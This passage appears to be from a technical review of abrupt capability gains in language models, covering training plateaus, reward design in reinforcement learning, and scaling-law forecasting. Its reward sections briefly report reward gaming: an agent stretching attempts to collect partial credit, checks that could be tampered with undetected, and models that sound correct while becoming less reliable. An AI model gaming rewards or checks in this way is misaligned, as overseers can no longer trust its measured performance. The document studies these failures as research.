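A transformer can copy a string by using one attention head to attend to the previous token and another to find where the same token occurred before. Baherwani and colleagues found that such attention patterns formed at the same time as the copying skill.

To test whether attention was the missing part, they took the last checkpoint without the skill and the first one with it. They ran the same prompt through both and, one head at a time, replaced the earlier model's attention pattern with the later model's. They then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that had most raised the correct token's probability, all at once, and the earlier checkpoint performed most of the task. No single head was enough because the skill needed several complementary patterns.

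This shows that the rest of the network could use the right attention pattern before the network had learned to produce it. But the two checkpoints were at most about 1,000 steps apart, and the experiment doesn't show how long the other parts had been able to do this. Selecting heads by their effect on the test prompt also biases the result upward. But in the copying task, the selected heads overlapped between prompts 4.7 times as much as expected by chance, so the selection was not purely specific to each prompt.

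Baherwani and colleagues then trained transformers on artificial tasks with a known attention pattern. In one task, the model has to predict the next row of cells, where each new cell depends on the previous cell in that position and its two neighbours. The loss fell smoothly for short rows, but for longer rows it plateaued and then fell abruptly. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. The objective was next-token prediction throughout, so the same objective can produce gradual or sudden learning, depending on how hard it is to find the relevant tokens.

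Adding attention heads shortened the search in these tasks, possibly because each head searches through patterns independently. That could be one reason larger Pythia models gained skills earlier.

### What happens during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu directly observed the search for an attention pattern in a one-layer transformer that learned to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. The share of attention on the positions needed for each answer rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. It was already rising between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved, so it is a precursor in the sense that it changes before the ability appears.

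Meanwhile, the model's outputs became repetitive. Within about 50 steps, some 80% of its output tokens were identical to the token that followed, and its internal representations of different positions had become nearly parallel. Large models go through a similar phase. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the average cosine similarity between representations fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

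To test which part of the network caused the plateau, Gopalani and Hu started training with some parts already set to their final trained values. With the final attention weights and input embeddings in place, the remaining layers learned without a significant plateau. Starting with the final feed-forward layer or the final embeddings alone didn't help. The model used no weight decay, and its attention layer had no softmax, so neither slow weight decay nor a saturated attention softmax can explain this plateau.

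### Hidden progress on sparse parity

The three-bit tasks of Michaud and colleagues are examples of sparse parity, the standard test case for plateaus. The input is a string of n random bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a fixed set of k of them. If three bits are relevant, a network that has found two of them still predicts no better than chance, because the third flips the answer half the time. With 50 bits, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 triples, and the product of any wrong triple has zero correlation with the answer.

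Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of networks on this problem and found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error in almost all of them. A random search for the right bits would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but no run did in a million trials, which suggests that gradient descent was not searching at random. Runs that began with the same weights also took similar times on different data, so the wait depended mostly on the starting weights.

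Their explanation is that the first gradients already favour the relevant bits very slightly, and training amplifies this advantage. A simplified version of a network they analysed shows how. The network multiplies three weighted sums, one for each relevant bit. If all three relevant weights equal w and the irrelevant bits are left out, the output is w³ times the right answer. Each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other two:

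dw/dt = w², so w(t) = w₀/(1 − w₀t)

Starting from w₀ = 0.01:

| Time | Weight on each relevant bit | Size of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |

The weights grow tenfold in the first 90 units of time, but the output remains tiny, and the many irrelevant bits can easily mask it. Barak and colleagues proved that their idealized network has an error of at least 49% for almost all of the time before it converges, compared with 50% for guessing.

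Changing the loss does little to this equation. While the output is close to zero, squared error, cross-entropy and hinge loss (which stops falling once an answer's margin is large enough) all have a nearly constant slope, so they multiply the speed of growth by different constants, which a change in the learning rate would cancel. In the experiments, networks solved the problem under all three losses. The plateau was absent in two wide networks with an unusual activation function that raises its input to the k-th power. That function suits a product of k bits, but choosing it requires knowing k.

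### Giving the network the answer to the hard part

If the search for an attention pattern causes the plateau, supplying the pattern should remove it. Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the right positions by ten from the start of training, and the network learned much faster. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the right positions' attention scores in their artificial tasks, which made learning smooth and almost immediate. With the bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length, and the model learned the task with 512-cell rows, where it had previously made no progress.

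This is the clearest example of an intervention that makes a sudden gain gradual. It changes the network's internal computation but not the loss. It works only if the developer knows which tokens matter for each prediction, and nobody knows this for most abilities in natural language.

### Rewarding or penalizing grammatical attention

Grammar is a partial exception, because linguists can specify which words in a sentence depend on each other. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) used these dependencies to change the training objective of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in masked words. In ordinary training, BERT's loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of that drop, some attention heads suddenly began to focus on grammatically related words. Soon afterwards, the model's scores on a grammar test jumped. The jumps remained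 under continuous metrics. The abrupt change in attention came at a consistent time across three random seeds, so it was fairly predictable.

Chen and colleagues then added a term for this kind of attention:

objective = masked-word loss + λ · Σ (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses grammatical attention and a negative one promotes it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests, and BLiMP tests whether the model rates a grammatical sentence as more likely than a similar ungrammatical one.

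| Grammatical attention | Masked-word loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Promotion made the attention pattern appear earlier and improved the loss early on, but the final model was much worse. It gave the masked word a typical probability of 9%, compared with 17% after ordinary training, and was no better at grammar. Evidently, rewarding a known part of a skill can keep the model from learning other things it needs.

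With suppression, the grammar scores showed no clear jump, but they also ended lower because the ability never developed fully. Judged only by the smoothness of the curve, the objective would have looked successful. The loss also had a different sudden drop at around step 6,000, when the model apparently found another strategy.

Brief suppression gave the best loss, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. It also made the later jump in grammatical attention come sooner and rise higher, so the version of the objective that produced the best model made the gain more abrupt. The worst models were those in which Chen and colleagues switched off the penalty during the early drop at step 6,000.

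### Learning from a half-trained teacher

Progressive distillation gives a small student network an easier intermediate target that nobody has to specify. The student learns from successive snapshots of a larger teacher, starting with ones taken before the teacher has finished training. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues tested this on sparse parity with 100 bits, six of them relevant, in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024). The teacher's hidden layer had 50,000 units and the student's had 100.

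The teacher's accuracy jumped at around 10 million steps. A student reached 100% accuracy when it learned first from a snapshot taken in the middle of the jump and then from the final teacher. It did not when the snapshot came from just before or just after the jump. During the jump, the teacher's predictions correlate with each relevant bit separately, so the student can find the bits one at a time. The final teacher gives only correct answers, which no longer reveal the individual bits.

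For d bits, k relevant ones and an acceptable error ε, Panigrahi and colleagues compare the number of examples needed:

with a mid-jump snapshot: about 2ᵏ · d²/ε² + k³

from the correct answers alone: at least about dᵏ⁻¹

These formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With d = 100, k = 6 and ε = 0.1, they give 64 million and 10 billion examples. The very wide teacher needed only about 10 million, so these numbers matter less than the difference in how the formulas grow. With three relevant bits, both formulas grow as d², so the intermediate target no longer has the advantage of slower growth. A finished teacher with a small remaining error could also reveal the relevant bits, but detecting them would take at least about 1/ε² examples, where ε is now the teacher's error.

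Progressive distillation also helped a small BERT model predict masked words in Wikipedia and books. Panigrahi and colleagues chose the first snapshot from the middle of the teacher's steepest drop in loss. This is a practical way to find a useful intermediate target in real text, but it only works after a larger model has gone through the drop. The method can therefore make a skill easier to pass on, but it doesn't help the first model acquire that skill.

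### Can a different loss reveal what squared error hides?

In theory, changing the loss can alter what a network is able to learn quickly. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, studied functions that depend on only a few of many inputs. They showed that the number of gradient measurements a learner needs to find the relevant inputs depends crucially on the loss. Under squared error, this number matches that for a learner that can measure only correlations between the answer and functions of the inputs.

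The reason lies in the slopes of the losses. For a prediction f and a right answer y:

slope of (f − y)² = 2(f − y)

slope of |f − y| = 1 if f is too high, −1 if it is too low

The slope of the squared error depends linearly on the target y, so averaging it over examples can give no information about y beyond its correlations. The slope of the absolute error depends on whether y is above or below the prediction, which can provide different information.

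An example makes the difference concrete. Take 100 random bits, each 1 or −1, of which four are relevant. The size of the answer is 5 plus the sum of the four bits, and its sign is their product:

| Relevant bits equal to −1 | Combinations, out of 16 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | −7 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The answer has zero correlation with every bit and every pair of bits, so a learner using squared error has to find all three relevant bits at once, out of 161,700 possible triples. Suppose the learner instead uses absolute error and currently predicts −5 for every input. This prediction is too high only when the answer is −7, which happens when exactly one relevant bit is −1. The slope of the error therefore has a correlation of magnitude 0.25 with each relevant bit and none with the others, so the learner can check the 100 bits one by one. This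 requires a suitable starting prediction, because at a prediction of 0 the slope gives only the answer's sign.

Transforming the answers first can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) shows that the amount of training needed to learn from correlations grows as d to the power of the function's "leap", roughly the number of new relevant inputs that the learner has to find at the same time. In the example, the leap is three. For certain polynomials, *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) cites a lower bound of about d^(p/2) examples for correlation methods, where p is the degree of the lowest informative term. A method that first transforms the answers needs only about d examples. With d = 1,000 and p = 6, that is a thousand examples instead of a billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

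However, this result gives little reason to replace cross-entropy in language models. The advantage comes from answers that are numbers with several possible values. In a yes-or-no problem such as parity, transforming the answer doesn't help, and the problem stays hard under any of these losses. Language models predict categories rather than numbers. If the five answers in the table were five tokens, even squared error would have a separate slope for the token "−7" that correlated with the individual bits.

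The distribution of the inputs may affect how long a plateau lasts more than the choice of loss function does. Parity is hard to learn partly because its input bits are balanced, with each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each bit is instead 1 in 75% of cases, the parity of three bits has a covariance of 0.19 with each relevant bit, compared with zero in the balanced case. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) finds that most sparse functions have a leap of one when the inputs are biased at random. Natural text is far from balanced, so sparse parity probably overstates how long plateaus must last.

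### Has a general-purpose loss smoothed a language model's skills?

No experiment has yet shown that changing the training objective makes capability gains gradual in general. The interventions that clearly removed a plateau relied on knowing the task. They supplied the right attention pattern, an activation function that matched the task, or a teacher model that had already learned the skill. The grammar term added to BERT's objective was also specific to one skill, and it either sharpened the jump or weakened the skill.

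The nearest general-purpose result comes from changing the training data. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on artificial sequences before ordinary text. The models tended to learn in-context repetition sooner, even when the training on artificial sequences is counted, but showed no consistent gain in continuing numbered lists. This evidence is only suggestive because there were four seeds and the timing varied so much. It also concerns when the skills appeared, not how quickly they rose.

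Their Pythia set-up, with ten seeds per model size, would also suit a test of softmax temperature or harmonic loss if the researcher saved checkpoints every few dozen steps instead of every 1,000. The researcher would have to compare results on single prompts as well as averages, because the average would also look smoother if a loss left each prompt's jump just as abrupt and only spread the jumps further apart.

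## Does the reward decide whether reinforcement learning improves a model in jumps?

Companies use reinforcement learning after pretraining to make language models better at mathematics, programming and operating software. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The developer decides how to score attempts, and an attempt thousands of tokens long may get only a single number, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token.

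With verifiable rewards, a program computes the score, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on the model's code. Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, give the objective as

objective = expected reward − β · KL(model, reference model)

The second term is a form of regularization. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so this term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the size of each update depends on an attempt's advantage:

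advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The group is the set of attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A sparse reward gives 1 for a fully correct result and 0 for anything else. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, for example by counting the tests a program passes. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that sparse rewards are reliable and hard for a model to manipulate.

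### A task with ten steps

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Let p be a logistic function of a single parameter θ, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and its slope is p(1 − p). The expected all-or-nothing reward is p¹⁰, and the expected average reward per step is p. Their slopes with respect to θ are:

all-or-nothing: 10p⁹ · p(1 − p) = 10p¹⁰(1 − p)

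per step: p(1 − p)

| Accuracy per step, p | Chance of full success | Slope, all-or-nothing | Slope, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000000009 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0049 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.085 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

At p = 0.5, the all-or-nothing slope is about 51 times smaller than the per-step slope. At p = 0.9, it is about 3.9 times larger. The two slopes are equal at p ≈ 0.77, where about 8% of attempts succeed completely.

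If θ grows at a rate equal to the slope, starting from p = 0.5, the learning curves are very different:

| Reward | Time to 10% full success | Time to 90% full success | Rise width |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 53.8 | 68.5 | 14.7 |
| Per step | 6.3 | 103.5 | 97.2 |
| Per step until p = 0.6, then all-or-nothing | 15.4 | 30.2 | 14.7 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the model's performance plateaus and then rises rapidly. With the per-step reward, the first successes come in less than an eighth of the time and the rise is spread over more than six times as much training, but the model takes longer to become reliable. A different learning rate would stretch or shrink each curve without changing its shape. Switching from one reward to the other shortens the wait before the rise, but the rise is as steep as with the all-or-nothing reward alone.

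The length of the plateau also depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from p = 0.3 instead of 0.5 increases the wait from 54 to about 3,900 with the all-or-nothing reward, but only from 6.3 to 9.9 with the per-step reward.

Exact match has the same p¹⁰ form. When used as a reward, it determines how much the model learns from each update, whereas using it as a test changes only how progress looks on a plot.

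According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), many real algorithms in effect maximize some transformation of the success probability when the reward is binary, so they don't always follow the slope of p¹⁰. If that transformation were the logarithm, the slope would be 10(1 − p), which is largest when the model is worst, and the expected gradient would have no plateau. But the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of attempts. At p = 0.5, a group of 16 attempts has a 98% chance of containing no successes, in which case no transformation helps.

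### Plateaus and jumps in language models

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained it on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The solutions were programs in a language the researchers had invented, so the model could not have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts at each problem.

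Training made no progress when the model was rewarded only for passing every test. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test. Sun and colleagues then used the share of tests passed as a warm-up reward before switching to the reward for passing every test. Fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 further steps, and then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

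They call this grokking, but it is closer to a plateau and drop, because the training reward stayed near zero. The warm-up made the jump possible without making it gradual, as in the last row of the table. A longer warm-up would probably not have helped, since the dense reward had already levelled off. In the ten-step example, improving the average step always leads to full success, but in Manufactoria, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct and may still be far from a solution.

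A plateau can also occur when the model sometimes succeeds from the start. Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using only the all-or-nothing reward. It solved some of the basic problems before training, but its success rate stayed low until about step 200 and then jumped to around 70%. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero even with the warm-up.

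Two methods made the jump come sooner but had side effects. Reusing earlier successful attempts slowed the final improvement, and showing the model which tests it had failed made training less stable.

Sparse rewards don't always lead to a jump. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent that answered questions by searching improved steadily when rewarded only for correct answers. It then levelled off around step 2,000, below the score of a smaller published agent.

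### When partial credit gets a model started

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of reward in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a sparse reward, and 92.2% after training with a dense reward. For the dense reward, another language model checked the solution for five intermediate results and gave exponentially more credit for later ones.

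With 128 test attempts per condition, the difference is far too large to be chance. But Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem and knew its intermediate results in advance. The experiment shows that a sparse reward can keep a model from learning something it could learn with a dense one, but not that dense rewards build more general skills. The researchers also compared final accuracy, not rise width.

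A simpler task rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Under the sparse reward, a model that initially produced it 3.5% of the time plateaued for about 40 steps and then reached 99.9%. A model that started at 0.5% reached only 10% under the sparse reward, but nearly 50% with a reward based on edit distance.

Some rewards described as dense give no credit before the first success. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a model with 1.5 billion weights to find a path through a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. It never succeeded. They tried two methods that score each intermediate step by how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer. Both methods estimate that chance by having a model finish the attempt several times. When every continuation fails, every step scores zero, so the dense reward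 gives the model no more to learn from than the sparse one.

They then used stronger models, which solved the task 65% or 85% of the time, to finish the attempts. This made 50–60% of the step scores non-zero, but the model being trained still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models were too different from the one being trained for their scores to be useful. Clay and colleagues' reward avoided both problems because it checked directly for known intermediate results.

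### Mixing easy and hard tasks

A developer can also keep the sparse reward and change the tasks. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a one-layer transformer that has to apply L operations in order and receives a reward only if the final result is right. It already knows how to carry out a single operation, so it only has to learn which one comes next. Under certain conditions, the gradient is proportional to

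Δᴸ · (1 − Δ)

Here Δ is the probability of the right next result minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. This has the same form as the ten-step example, with Δ in place of p.

Huang and colleagues then trained on a mixture of lengths, each R times the one before. Let d be the number of possible results, C the strength of the single-operation skill, L_max the longest length and η the learning rate. Between mastering one length (99% success) and making visible progress on the next (1%), the wait is, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

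large gaps between lengths: about (L_max/η) · d^(C − 1)

constant ratio R: at most (L_max/η) · d^(CR/(C + R) − 1)

With d = 100, C = 5 and R = 3, the powers of d are 100 million and 56, so the graded mixture shortens the wait by a factor of more than a million. The theorem concerns very large d, so these numbers only illustrate how strong the effect can be. If the gaps between lengths are small, the model is still learning from one length when the next begins to give it a useful signal, whereas with large gaps the gradient from the easier length has almost vanished by then.

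The graded mixture shortens the plateaus but doesn't eliminate them. Once progress on a length becomes visible, the upper bound on the time to master it is the same in both cases, roughly (L_max/η) times that length, so the proof gives no reason to expect a more gradual rise on any single length. The average over all lengths can look smoother because the separate rises follow one another more closely, as with the discrete skills in the quantization model.

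Experiments on multiplication are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward only for the exact product. When the model trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, its accuracy exceeded 90% within 100 steps. On five-digit numbers alone, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. They also trained this model and a larger one on mixtures of lengths. When the lengths were close together, such as every length from three to nine digits, the models learned them one after another, and accuracy rose above zero even on the longest. With larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, the models plateaued for a long time before learning the next length, and accuracy on the longest never rose above zero.

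The easier tasks must also teach something the harder ones need. Prakash and Buvanesh got their model to solve the large graphs by mixing in graphs that had five branches of five nodes, without changing the reward or the algorithm. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then guess. Graphs with very short branches didn't help either, because the model could look up the answer without searching. A mixture of all four kinds worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which tasks are useful.

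Sun and colleagues found that even tasks of similar difficulty can differ in whether practice on them prepares a model for another task. Practice on recognizing colour patterns prepared their model for puzzles about finding a colour sequence, but practice on puzzles that treat colours as binary digits did not. Researchers can therefore easily construct a range of difficulty for multiplication, where the number of digits measures difficulty, but doing so is much harder for an ability whose component skills nobody has identified.

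### Dense rewards in a large agent

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used a dense reward to train a much larger model, with 122 billion weights, to complete tasks in a Linux terminal. Each task comes with a set of automatic checks, and the reward is

reward = number of checks passed / 20

Yang and colleagues calculate the reward by dividing the number of checks passed by 20 for every task, so passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. They chose a fixed divisor because their harder tasks have more checks. The model receives the reward only once, at the end of an attempt that can involve hundreds of commands. A second network, called a critic, predicts the reward from the attempt so far, which helps identify the useful actions during training.

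They report three main training runs, scored by the share of 89 separate test tasks that the model completed:

| Training tasks | Reward | Score before | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax-15k | All-or-nothing | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| RST-38k | Checks passed | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| T1-15k | Checks passed | 49.4% | 64.0% |

Both runs with the dense reward gained much more than the all-or-nothing run, but the table doesn't isolate the reward's effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiment that changes only the reward. The all-or-nothing run and the best run also differed in their tasks, starting model and use of a technique for keeping training consistent with the model's behaviour during its attempts. The all-or-nothing run started with an untrained critic.

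The algorithm seems to matter too. A run using GRPO, which has no critic, with the same dense reward and T1-15k tasks scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, while the main run had reached 56.2% at step 10.

The results also don't show whether the dense reward made improvement gradual. In the best run, the score stayed between 55% and 57% from step 20 to step 60, then reached 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. The late gains amount to only a few of the 89 tasks, and an average over tasks can rise gradually even if the model improves suddenly on each one.

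### What partial credit can teach

In the ten-step example, the model can't earn a high per-step reward without also becoming good at the whole task. In practice, partial credit often matches the goal less closely. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, with the remaining 0.4 depending on the share of tests passed. Suppose a serious attempt at a hard problem either passes every test or crashes. If 20% of such attempts succeed, their average reward is 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36. A program that only prints "hello" gets 0.6. Serious attempts get a higher average reward only once more than half of them succeed, so this reward could steer a weak model away from the attempts it needs to learn from.

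Yang and colleagues (2026) also report that, in earlier experiments with a model of 27 billion weights, rewarding the number of checks passed led to attempts with more and more turns, with no apparent limit. They attribute this to the incentive to prolong an attempt to pass more checks. In the 122-billion-weight model, the average number of turns during training doubled from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. On the test tasks, however, the average rose from 32 turns before reinforcement learning to 94 after it. The score also rose, so some of the extra work was evidently useful, but on several tasks that it failed, the model used hundreds of turns and ran out of time.

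Longer attempts do not prove exploitation. In another of their runs, turns rose from 22 to 30 because a fault had erased most of the agent's record of its earlier work, so it repeated that work. Their main defence against exploitation is to remove tasks with weak checks or shortcuts before training. The checks still run inside the environment that the agent controls, where nothing detects tampering.

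A rising partial reward can also give a false impression of progress. Clay and colleagues trained one version of their model to avoid the right answer to the AIME problem, then trained it with the dense reward. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps, which may be right, but someone watching only the reward would have overestimated the model's ability to solve the problem.

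Dense rewards can also be too weak once a model is already fairly accurate. In the film-quotation task, a model that already produced the quotation fairly often ended up less accurate with the edit-distance reward than with the sparse one. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to get the last details exactly right. The ten-step example has the same weakness, since the per-step reward has a smaller slope than the sparse reward once p passes 0.77.

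*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the reward comes from a model that judges reasoning steps, training may favour steps that merely look plausible, so that the trained model sounds correct while becoming less reliable. But not every odd behaviour under such rewards comes from exploiting them. *ExpRL* (2026) found that a model trained with step-by-step rewards mostly stopped marking where its steps began. The main cause was probably a limit on answer length, because the number of steps stayed much more varied in a similar model trained without that limit.

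A common compromise is to start with partial credit and end with a reward for correct final answers only. Wang, Gao and Ke first rewarded models for filling in missing steps of a solution or putting shuffled steps in order, then rewarded only correct answers. First-attempt accuracy was on average 9.86% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary training on verifiable rewards. The final stage removes the incentive to collect partial credit without finishing. But in the ten-step example, it brings back the steep rise if the switch comes before the model can do the whole task.

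## Can a capability be forecast before it appears?

A steep rise is less of a problem for a developer who knows when it will come. Researchers can forecast one by training a series of small models and extrapolating to a larger model that nobody has trained yet, or by watching a single training run and predicting what will happen later in it. Researchers describe several recent methods as scaling laws, but they have tested some of them only within a run.

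### From compute to loss to score

Extrapolation across model sizes usually takes two steps. The first predicts the large model's loss from the losses of small ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula:

loss = ε + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and ε is the loss that would remain at any scale. The second step converts the loss into a test score, using a curve fitted to existing models. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe the common choice, an S-shaped logistic curve:

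score = chance + (ceiling − chance) / (1 + e^(k · (loss − L₀)))

Suppose a four-option test has a chance level of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, with k = 20 and L₀ = 2:

| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 25.2% |
| 2.2 | 26.3% |
| 2.1 | 33.9% |
| 2.0 | 62.5% |
| 1.95 | 79.8% |
| 1.9 | 91.1% |

Near the middle of the curve, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. If a developer predicts a loss of 2.0 and the model reaches 1.95, the loss forecast is off by less than 3%, but the score forecast is off by 17 points. It can also be hard to forecast from small models. If all of them have losses of 2.2 or more, they score within 1.3 points of guessing, and chance alone moves a score by about that much on a 1,000-question test, so a developer can't tell from their scores where the rise will begin. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39%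 of tasks scale reliably.

### Helping small models off the floor

When small models fail a task completely, a forecaster can give them help, such as extra training, and measure how much they need. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a family of models on varying amounts of data from the task, then fitted a law that includes the amount of data. Setting that amount to zero gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning. The reasoning is that a small model that learns a task from a few examples was probably closer to being able to do it than one that needs thousands.

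van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, treat fine-tuning as one case of a more general method. They leave the weights alone and give the model hints during the test. They show it the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they add a stronger model's logits to its own at every token. They then fit a single law to compute and hints together:

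score = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, H is the strength of the hint, and σ is the S-shaped function used for token losses. B and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is a floor for models that still fail almost every question. Stronger hints and more compute move the score along the same curve. With β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 8, for example, raising H from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute. Small models with hints can therefore trace the part of the curve that only much larger models reach without hints.

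The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with one recipe, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the model trained with 10²³ scored 25.9%. A hinted law fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted that score to within 3 points. A standard law's prediction from the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

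This is good evidence that small models can reveal a coming jump, but the test was not blind, because Van Adrichem and colleagues had already seen the largest models' scores when they chose the form of the law. The forecast also needs several seeds. With one seed at each level of compute, the average error on Delphi was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. Because the hints come from worked solutions, the method can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

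### How far small experiments reach

Lourie and colleagues studied how small the models in such a series can be. They fitted the loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights, and it extrapolated well to models with up to 268 million, about eight times the largest in the fit. This worked only after heavy tuning of hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 random combinations of settings per model size, they found no usable trend. With 64 the trend was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

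Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. For models with 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding such a setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A researcher who tries only a few settings for each will underestimate the small model's performance and get the slope wrong.

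Extrapolating much further than tenfold is unreliable even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to independent sets of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values of ε, which dominates the loss of large models. The choice of how to fit ε can reverse a comparison between two designs. When they compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, one was better across the tested sizes. The other appeared to overtake it at larger sizes if each design had its own ε, but not if both shared the same one. A comparison of two training objectives in small models could easily run into the same ambiguity.

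Changing the objective also makes it harder to predict scores from loss. Lourie and colleagues assume that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities. They expect this to hold across model sizes and architectures, but not when the training data change. They don't discuss new objectives, but harmonic loss values, for example, are not comparable with ordinary cross-entropy values. To compare models trained with these two objectives, a researcher would have to measure the cross-entropy of both on the same held-out text, then check whether models with equal cross-entropy still get equal scores.

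### Same compute, newer models

Training methods improve over time, so a forecast based on compute can go out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied this in thousands of open models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. Both sets covered the same range of compute, so the test measures how well the boundary holds over time but not whether it extrapolates to larger models.

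On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of 98%. This is a weak check, since a boundary drawn far too high would also pass, with 100% of models below it. Zhang and colleagues also report a measure that penalizes a boundary for being too high. On that measure, averaged over the six tests, the fitted curve's error was about 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignores compute.

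Newer models kept exceeding the boundary on difficult mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest releases. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. A model of a given size can therefore gain an ability through better data or training, and a forecast based only on scale will miss that gain.

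### Extrapolating a single run

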